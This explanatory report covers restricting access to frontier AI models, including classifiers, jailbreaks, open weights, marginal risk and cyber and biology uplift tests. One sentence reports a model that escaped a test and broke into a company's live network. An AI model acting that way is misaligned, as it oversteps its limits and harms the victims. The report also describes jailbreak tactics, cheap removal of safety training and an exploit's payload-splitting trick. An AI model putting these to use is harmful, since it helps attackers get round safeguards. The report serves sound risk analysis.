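# Restricting access to general-purpose AI models: when it is justified and how risk tiers can be separated

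## What a closed platform can control

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually keep the model files on their own servers or a cloud partner's, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. This kind of service, called a closed platform, lets the developer decide who may use a model and for what. For example, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of vetted organizations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure.

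*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window and filters. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two systems that use the same model but differ in their filters. In Fable, filters pass risky requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic switches some of those filters off for Mythos users. The cybersecurity partners had only the cybersecurity filters lifted, so AWS (2026), a cloud partner that offers both systems, was slightly too broad in describing Mythos 5 as the same model without the filters.

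### Why one model gets two sets of terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had finished a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's scientists used Mythos 5 to speed up drug design. The same model is also very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and nobody trained a separate model for that.

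Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system need the answer, and the request's wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

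The worry about the second person is uplift, the added chance of success or saving in effort that a model gives someone trying to cause harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. That gives a good deal of uplift to an attacker who could not have written the code, or who would have needed weeks, but almost no uplift to one who could have downloaded a working exploit elsewhere.

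### Five points of control

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty controls that a provider can apply while a model is in use. Fifteen already had some commercial version in production at large providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For restricting access, the twenty controls amount to five decisions.

The host decides who has an account. At a minimum, it requires a login that links requests to a customer, and it can ask for more. Ansari reports that Anthropic's privacy policy provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. A trusted access program is a stricter form of the same control, giving vetted people or organizations capabilities withheld from the public.

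The platform also decides which requests get an answer, usually with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges risky. For example, if someone asks Fable 5 to write an attack on a company's network, the classifier can stop the model from replying. Classifiers err in both directions. If a nurse asks which antibiotics work against anthrax and the classifier blocks the request because it mistakes the question for weapons research, that is a false positive. If an attacker gets a forbidden answer by presenting the request as a scene in a novel, that is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a class of requests and is much more serious than a trick that works once. Some misuse needs no jailbreak. Wybitul describes attackers who break a plainly harmful question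 into innocent-looking ones, each of which a classifier might reasonably let through.

The host chooses which model answers, so it can send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This is called fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for Fable 5's successor, by November 2026 most applications sent flagged requests to older models, using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

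The fourth decision is what the host logs and for how long. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google generally keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain designated models. Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. It argued that some attacks are spread over many requests, each harmless on its own, so detecting them requires a record of those requests. Customers with confidential data have reason to dislike this, and Anthropic allowed some of them an exception for Fable 5.2.

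Finally, the host can withdraw access from one account or from everyone. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers three days after the June launch to comply with a government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later restored them.

Ansari's count of fifteen includes controls that exist, whether or not they would hold against a determined opponent. He finds them ready only where the company running the service cooperates and the user has low to medium skill, and he finds none adequate against a service run by a hostile state. Even an honest company sees requests and answers but can only guess what people do with the answers afterwards.

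### What happens when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues list several arrangements between full secrecy and full openness: a chat application, an interface through which other programs send requests, and an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). In all of these, the weights stay with the host. If the host publishes them, it loses all five controls, because each control operates on the server between the user and the weights, and a person with a private copy can run the model without that server.

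Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware needs no account and leaves no log with the developer. The developer can publish a safety classifier alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out and is unlikely to set up a fallback to a weaker model. The weights do carry the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that training can be undone cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Retraining can also remove safeguards from a hosted model if the host offers fine-tuning, but the host has a chance to notice and close the account.

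Developers cannot reliably withdraw an open-weight model either. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can delete the file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that low-skilled users do not have to strip the safeguards themselves, because a more capable group can do it once and publish the result. But it adds that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

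The framework by Tse and colleagues is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that plans to release a model's weights can therefore use a closed platform first, but it can't return the model to one after the weights are published.

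The same fact produces the benefits of openness. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from Kapoor and colleagues, that distinguish open-weight models. Two are losses of control, since nobody can rescind access or monitor use. The other three are broader access, easier customization and the ability to run the model locally. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. Users lose these benefits when a developer keeps its weights closed.

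Closed weights can also be stolen, and everything a closed platform controls depends on keeping them secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centers could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Structured access

The argument for running powerful models this way predates the models it now applies to. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used the term "structured access" for controlled, arm's-length interactions between a user and an AI system. The aim was to "prevent dangerous AI capabilities from being widely accessible" while preserving access to capabilities that people can use safely.

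AI researchers were then debating which models and how much code to publish. Shevlane thought that choosing how much to publish could not limit what a model was used for, because a model file is both a tool and information that people can copy. If the developer discloses too little, nobody can use the model, and if it discloses enough to make the model work, people can use it for any purpose. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute for that code online could use the model without restriction, while the rest could not use it at all. Hosting avoids the problem because it lets people use the model without giving them a copy. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

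The scheme must control modification and reproduction as well as use, since a user who can alter or rebuild the model can remove any limit on its use. Controls on use can be built into the model or into the procedure around it. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could refuse access to people who want the model for diagnosis. Reproduction is hard to prevent because a user can copy a model without having its files. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Fable 5's classifiers therefore screen for distillation as well as for hacking and biology.

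Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered from 2020 through a hosted interface. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. It also wanted to stop outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on the model. But a host can loosen its rules as easily as it can tighten them, and OpenAI's caution did not last. In November 2022 it released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

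One objection to closed platforms is that they concentrate power in the hands of AI companies, which also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Shevlane replies that publishing a model doesn't distribute this power, because it lets each user run the model but gives nobody a say over how others use it. Shevlane also argues that the people who gain most from unrestricted technology are often those who already have power. An employee, for example, can't simply decide to put the boss under AI surveillance. Both points seem right, but neither shows that a company will use its position well. Shevlane more or less concedes this by proposing that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

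### Tiers

A host that can tell users and requests apart can sort them into risk tiers, which are levels of access that each have their own permitted capabilities, permitted users and safeguards. In Wybitul's illustration from pathogen biology, anyone may ask about basic facts, but users must pass an identity check to get protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR and hold a biosafety certificate to ask the question about viral surface proteins.

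Toh and Jain instead sort whole systems into tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and safety, and the worst score decides the tier. This is simpler to administer and may do little harm for a specialized system. For a general-purpose model, however, one dangerous ability can place all the harmless ones in the most restricted tier. Wybitul avoids this by assigning tiers to subjects within a single model, but that approach works only if somebody can reliably tell which subject a request belongs to.

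### Three questions in one decision

Disputes over restricting a model often conflate three questions. The first is whether to restrict anything, which depends on how much the model would help an attacker beyond what they could get elsewhere, and on what legitimate users would lose.

If the answer is yes, the next question is whether the restriction can be limited to the high-risk capability. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an earlier language model, partly because the smaller ones wrote less convincing fake news. Shevlane observes that the smaller ones were also worse at everything else. Fable 5 was an attempt to restrict access more narrowly, but at launch Anthropic still chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model because it preferred overly broad safeguards to a later release.

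Most use of these models is for routine coding, writing, analysis or customer service, with no special need for dangerous capabilities. A company that runs its customer service on Fable 5 needs to know which model is answering, how long the host keeps its customers' messages, and whether the model will still be available next week. When Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in June, such a company lost access along with everyone else, and a more precise classifier would not have helped it once the order had come.

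## Test whether the model adds danger beyond what is already available

Restricting a model prevents harm only if four conditions are all met. Somebody must want to carry out an attack and be able to do the parts the model doesn't help with. The model must raise that person's chance of success. There must be no free tool that would raise it as much. And a successful attack must do a great deal of damage.

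The links need different kinds of evidence. Evidence about attackers comes from past attacks, criminal cases and intelligence about who is trying. There is plenty for computer crime, and Anthropic expects people to work hard at getting round its safeguards because attacks are profitable. There is very little for biological weapons, so estimates of the number of attempts rest largely on expert judgment. To estimate the chance of success, evaluators have to compare attackers, or people standing in for them, with and without the model. To assess the substitute, they have to run the same test on free models and ordinary tools, with as much effort and expert help as in the test of the model. The damage estimate has to allow for existing defenses, since an exploit for a flaw that everyone has patched can do little damage.

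Developers usually argue the opposite, that a model is safe enough to release. Such an argument is called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defense standard in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, "that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous task and so needs no special safeguards. Once tests show that it can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. There is a case for restricting access when neither argument holds for open access.

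When the evidence is thin, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Thin evidence favors restriction if the developer must show that release is safe, but it favors release if the people who want a restriction must show danger. The operator of a closed platform can loosen its rules later, whereas nobody can undo an attack, so it seems reasonable to lean towards restriction for a few weeks while the tests run. As a permanent rule, though, the same argument would justify restricting almost anything new.

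### A worked safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the model's expected harm below a threshold, such as a given number of deaths a year. To do so, it must defend three claims: that the model is dangerous only because it helps novices along one known route, that the safeguards keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that they will keep working for as long as the model is available. Experts' interpretation of capability tests supports the first claim, and a commitment to keep testing and fix problems within a month supports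 the third.

Most of the work goes into the claim about the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the route. A red team, people whom the developer pays to get past the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how long each answer takes to get. The red team has to be more skilled than the average novice and at least as well equipped, or the test will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A separate team estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, because banning the main red team would stop it from looking for jailbreaks.

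An uplift model turns those hours into harm. In slightly simplified notation, the expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × P

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success and P is the average chance of success. P depends on how long attackers persist. If p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many attackers are willing to spend t days, then P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The developer calculates R for a world with the protected model and for a world without it, and the difference is the uplift.

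In the formula, safeguards are a delay. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can make 20 a day, which takes five days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 35 as on day 5 with an unprotected model, so an attacker who gives up after a month never reaches that chance.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that it fits some cases badly. It works only when harm develops slowly enough for the developer to react. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. A novice trying to make a pathogen might well need months, but an attacker who wants one working exploit may need only a night. The set of requests would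 also have to cover a great many kinds of attack. Their example is therefore easier to apply to biology than to hacking, which is the subject of most of the 2026 evidence.

The result also depends on what the model is compared with. A developer who compares it with a world without AI will calculate a larger uplift than one who compares it with the free models attackers already have.

### Marginal risk

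A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond freely available tools and models. The idea entered the AI debate through an argument about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much danger publishing weights adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The same comparison can be made for a closed model.

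Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for testing whether a model adds risk. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, presents evidence that the model adds to the risk, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could on its own show an added risk, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

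To measure how much danger a model adds, a researcher has to give the test task to people who have only the web as well. The usual mistake is to leave out this baseline. A researcher asks a model about pandemic pathogens, gets accurate answers and reports a danger, though the same facts may be on Wikipedia.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain attack each year, and their chance of success depends on the best tool they can get.

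| Best tool available | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 10 |
| Free models when the new model launches | 2% | 20 |
| The new model | 5% | 50 |
| Free models some months later | 4.5% | 45 |

Compared with no AI, the new model produces 40 extra successful attacks, which is its gross effect. Withholding it would prevent only 30 of them, because the other 10 attackers would have succeeded with free models anyway. The marginal effect is therefore 30, and it falls to 5 once someone publishes an open-weight model that gives attackers a 4.5% chance of success.

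At that point the danger is greater, but the case for restricting this particular model is weaker. Even with the restriction in place, 45 attacks succeed each year instead of 20. Better safeguards on the closed model would barely help, since attackers who get stuck can switch to the free one. The restriction's remaining effect is also hard to measure, because an error of half a percentage point in either estimate is as large as the difference between them.

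Comparing each release only with what is already available can miss danger that builds up over several releases. Attackers' success rate with free models might rise from 2% to 4.5% over five releases, in steps of half a point. Each developer could then correctly say that its release added only five successful attacks, although together the releases added 25. An analyst can catch this by also comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date.

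In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to automated tools for finding security flaws and judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to such tools than attackers, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. The 2026 tests bear directly on the second assumption.

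### Tests of Mythos-class models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected software companies and defenders when it announced the model in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the company's evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They mostly compared the model with Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that anyone could pay to use.

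In one test, the models had to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models tried to crash programs from about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

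Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This is more directly relevant to uplift than the benchmark scores are, because these engineers could not have written the exploit themselves. It is still an anecdote, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how many such attempts failed.

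All this comes from Anthropic, which built the model, and outsiders can check only part of it. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at publication, so Anthropic withheld their details. It hired professional security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a small system and retrieving hidden text. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of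 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Other developers soon came close. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put GPT-5.5 at 3 in 10, while a newer version of Mythos Preview had risen to 6 in 10 and had also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per model, the difference between two successes and three is not meaningful. The difference between three and six is more suggestive but could still be luck.

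One common mistake in reading results like these is to rely on a saturated benchmark, a test that the best models have nearly maxed out. Only six of AISI's shorter tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Two models with equal scores near the maximum may not be equally dangerous. Anthropic's researchers had the same problem with their own benchmarks, so they turned to zero-days, which are previously unknown software flaws. A test of finding zero-days has no maximum score, and a model can't have memorized them from its training data.

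The other mistake is to assume that a model that completes a laboratory task could carry out a real attack. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, the designers have made sure the attack can be completed, no human defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real company's security staff might stop the intruder early. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already entered. That is a narrower claim than most headlines about the test made, but many small businesses, schools and clinics have systems roughly like these.

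### What small models could do with the same bugs

Anthropic's critics questioned whether Mythos Preview lacked substitutes. If cheap, freely downloadable models could find the same flaws, withholding it would achieve little. The debate that followed is hard to understand without separating three tasks.

The easiest task is to spot a flaw in a function (a short block of code) that somebody has already picked out. One of the bugs Anthropic showcased was in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. A function copied data from the network into a space with only 96 bytes left, without checking how long the data was. A competent programmer who reads those few lines and knows where the data comes from has a good chance of seeing the problem.

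Finding the bug in a whole codebase is much harder. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines, and most code that looks suspicious is harmless because of a check somewhere else. The searcher has to decide where to look and rule out the false alarms.

Exploiting the bug takes a further skill, which a person or model that is good at finding flaws may lack. The attacker could overwrite only about 304 bytes, but the instructions for taking over the machine needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview got round this by splitting the instructions across 15 network requests.

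Fort tested the first task in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. He gave eight small or cheap models the vulnerable FreeBSD function, told them what it did and that the length of the data came from the network, and asked for an assessment. All eight found the bug. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

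Results were mixed on a subtler bug in OpenBSD, another operating system. One of the eight models identified the full chain of errors, another identified most of it, and one labeled the code secure. A reader then pointed out that a small model also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired code. Only one was right every time, and three were wrong every time. This considerably weakens the headline result, since eight models that flagged every function as vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight.

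Fort said that the experiment did not show open models finding and exploiting the bug from start to finish. When he asked the models how to deal with the 304-byte limit, none of their answers involved splitting the instructions across requests. Several answers gave other methods that he found plausible, but nobody ran them. His main point was that the software and expertise around a model matter as much as the model. People who cited the test as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special claimed more than he had.

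Semgrep, another company that sells code-checking tools, made the task harder. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs with each of five models: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. When the models got the whole file containing the OpenBSD bug, only one run in forty named the right function as its main finding and gave part of the reason. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function first in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 named it in seven, but only after first giving a wrong answer.

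Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find the bugs without "extremely revealing hints". Fort's test did include hints, and his prompt for the OpenBSD bug even mentioned the arithmetic problem behind it. But the models did better in Semgrep's own tests than its conclusion suggests. When given only the vulnerable FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each identified the bug in all eight runs. For DeepSeek's model, Semgrep's text reports no successes on that function, while its tables show at least two. Eight runs is also few compared with the thousand that Anthropic made on OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000 and found that bug along with several dozen other findings.

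By then, Fort had already tried a whole codebase. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, asks it first for a briefing on the file and then for bugs, and has it recheck each finding several times. Given the full FreeBSD file, five of six models found the showcased bug in at least two of three runs. GPT-5.4 found it in all three, but had found it in only two of eight runs on the same file in Semgrep's test. The numbers are small and Fort built the scanner knowing what it should find, but the contrast supports his view that much depends on the system around the model.

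He then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, and it reported hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with help from stronger coding assistants, and some were real and previously unknown. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. Model fees came to less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar checked how far this holds on models that run on a home computer. clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and neither reported the known bug on the first run. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps, one model found it 17 times out of 17 and the other 11 times out of 14, so the first misses were partly bad luck. The false alarms persisted on repetition. Of 30 findings that one model had marked as valid, only one was a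 real defect, and it was not the known bug. An extra step to check whether an attacker could reach the flaw cut the 30 to five.

Testers got different results with the same models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug, but the model missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. The tests used different prompts, tools, numbers of attempts and standards for a correct answer. None of them included Mythos Preview, because the testers had no access to it. Every company involved, including Anthropic, also had a commercial interest in the results.

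Cheap models probably already gave a skilled team much of the help with finding bugs, provided that the team could build a scanner and sort through false alarms. A novice would have got much less. The critics therefore weakened the case for restricting Mythos Preview as a bug-finder, at least where the attackers are competent. They did little to weaken the case based on exploitation, because none of their tests required a model to produce a working exploit. Anthropic's comparison showed the widest gap in exploitation, 181 against 2, and Semgrep's *Mythos* also says the model's biggest advance is there.

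### A free model catches up

Testing properly for a free substitute requires running both models on the same tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. They switched off the safeguards on the closed American models so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

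*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. The models were given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it did complete the attack in one of ten attempts. The restricted models therefore still had no free substitute for writing exploits, but a poor one was about to become available for attacking weakly defended networks.

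Open-weight models quickly got better at hacking. That summer, AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind. In December, it tested Moonshot's next model, whose weights had been public since November, against Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* cites AISI's counts for one network, where Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

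Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). For this kind of attack, the marginal effect of Mythos 5 fell to around zero within six months of its launch, as in the last row of the invented example. Its ability to break into networks is therefore no longer a reason to keep it restricted.

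The case for exploits is less clear. The new networks test whether a model can complete an intrusion, which it may do well without being able to write a new exploit for a modern browser. Kimi K3 had failed all 41 browser-exploit tasks in July, so the people deciding on access need that test repeated on its successor. They also need to repeat both tests for each new restricted model, since Mythos 5 was by then no longer Anthropic's strongest.

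### Biology

The best way to measure uplift in biology is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model, and give both groups the same laboratory or planning task. The internet-only group serves as the baseline. Results can easily differ between novices and experts. A trial with novices tests whether the model can make up for missing training, and a trial with experts tests whether it adds anything for people who could already do much of the work.

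Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. But the models in those studies were at least two years older than Mythos 5, and a study can find no significant increase because it was too small to detect one.

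Later capability tests look more worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting failed experiments. This is compatible with the early studies because AISI compared models with people, while an uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. Someone could get excellent advice from a model on growing a virus and still fail by contaminating every dish. But novices normally lack help with troubleshooting and can't easily get it from a search engine, so the early results are a weak guide to current models.

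For Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a test that is more relevant to experts than to novices. It used adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Each model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The answers came from unpublished experiments by Dyno Therapeutics, so no model could have memorized them. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, outperformed specialized protein models.

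Specialized models are a better baseline than most biology tests have, because a skilled researcher would otherwise use them. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting. Someone designing a dangerous virus would also have to get infection, transmission and immune evasion right, and then make the virus. The result is evidence that the model can help a capable virologist with one step, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed or whether a novice would benefit.

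Anthropic nevertheless kept Fable 5 from answering most biology questions, partly because it was worried about well-resourced attackers. The main argument for this restriction is the amount of damage an attack could do. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a pandemic, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. That is only one extra success per century, but if it killed a million people, the model would add 10,000 expected deaths a year. No trial of practical size could detect a change from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the number of groups is also a guess. Decisions about biology may therefore have to rest on estimates that nobody can check, whereas in hacking, repeated tests can show within months that a restriction no longer serves its purpose.

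## Weigh what a restriction prevents against what it costs

Withholding a model that is good at hacking delays attackers, who usually get a similar one later, as they did with Mythos 5. The benefit is the attacks prevented during the delay, plus later attacks that fail because defenders used the time to fix their software. The downside is the loss of whatever legitimate users would have done with the model in those months, which for some would have included fixing software.

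### How long the delay lasts

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by counting the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored as well. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using an aggregate measure of ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. On that measure, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. There is little sign that the lag is shrinking, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months. The best open model was closer than average in December, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind on the same chart.

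For hacking, Lee and Barry (2026) based the estimate in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated a gap of four to seven months from two kinds of test. On short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few such networks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, AISI thought the newer, narrower gap had "broadly held".

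Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, according to Epoch's numbers. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. For planning, six months seems a fair guess for the lag in hacking, give or take a couple of months. That is an average over many skills, and a particular skill, such as writing browser exploits, may take longer to spread to open models.

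When the free model does arrive, it is often cheaper to run and has weaker safeguards. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

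Free models can be useful to attackers and still be worse than a restricted model, as Kimi K3 was at writing exploits in July. This gap weakens the argument in Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restriction is no longer worth the trouble because free models are already "extremely useful" for organizing attacks. Whether a half-year delay is worthwhile depends on what attackers and defenders do during it.

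### What attackers use AI for

In September, Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for security staff, reviewed the public evidence on how ordinary criminals use AI. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) finds that attackers use it to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out some steps of an attack. Sanabria had seen little evidence that they use it to create zero-days, and no increase in zero-day use overall. His best guess is that criminals don't need to look for new flaws because they still get in easily through ones that are years old.

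If Sanabria is right, withholding a model because it is good at developing new exploits prevents few ordinary crimes at present. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can run a whole intrusion, so withholding a model with that ability might prevent more.

Spies have gone further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in the fall of 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in one Asian country. Booz Allen is relaying other people's reports, and it is a defense contractor that wants the United States to speed up its own AI for attack and defense. It also cites a July intrusion into a company's live network after a model escaped from a test. The intrusion is evidence of what models can do, but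 no criminal or spy was using the model.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", led Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, to ask whether he had underrated the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. But a disclosure is a flaw that somebody has reported, so a rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are doing well. Lambert himself thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like "the system working".

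A restriction probably prevents a modest number of hacking attacks by criminals and a larger number by state groups, but state groups are also the attackers best able to steal a model or build their own.

### Project Glasswing

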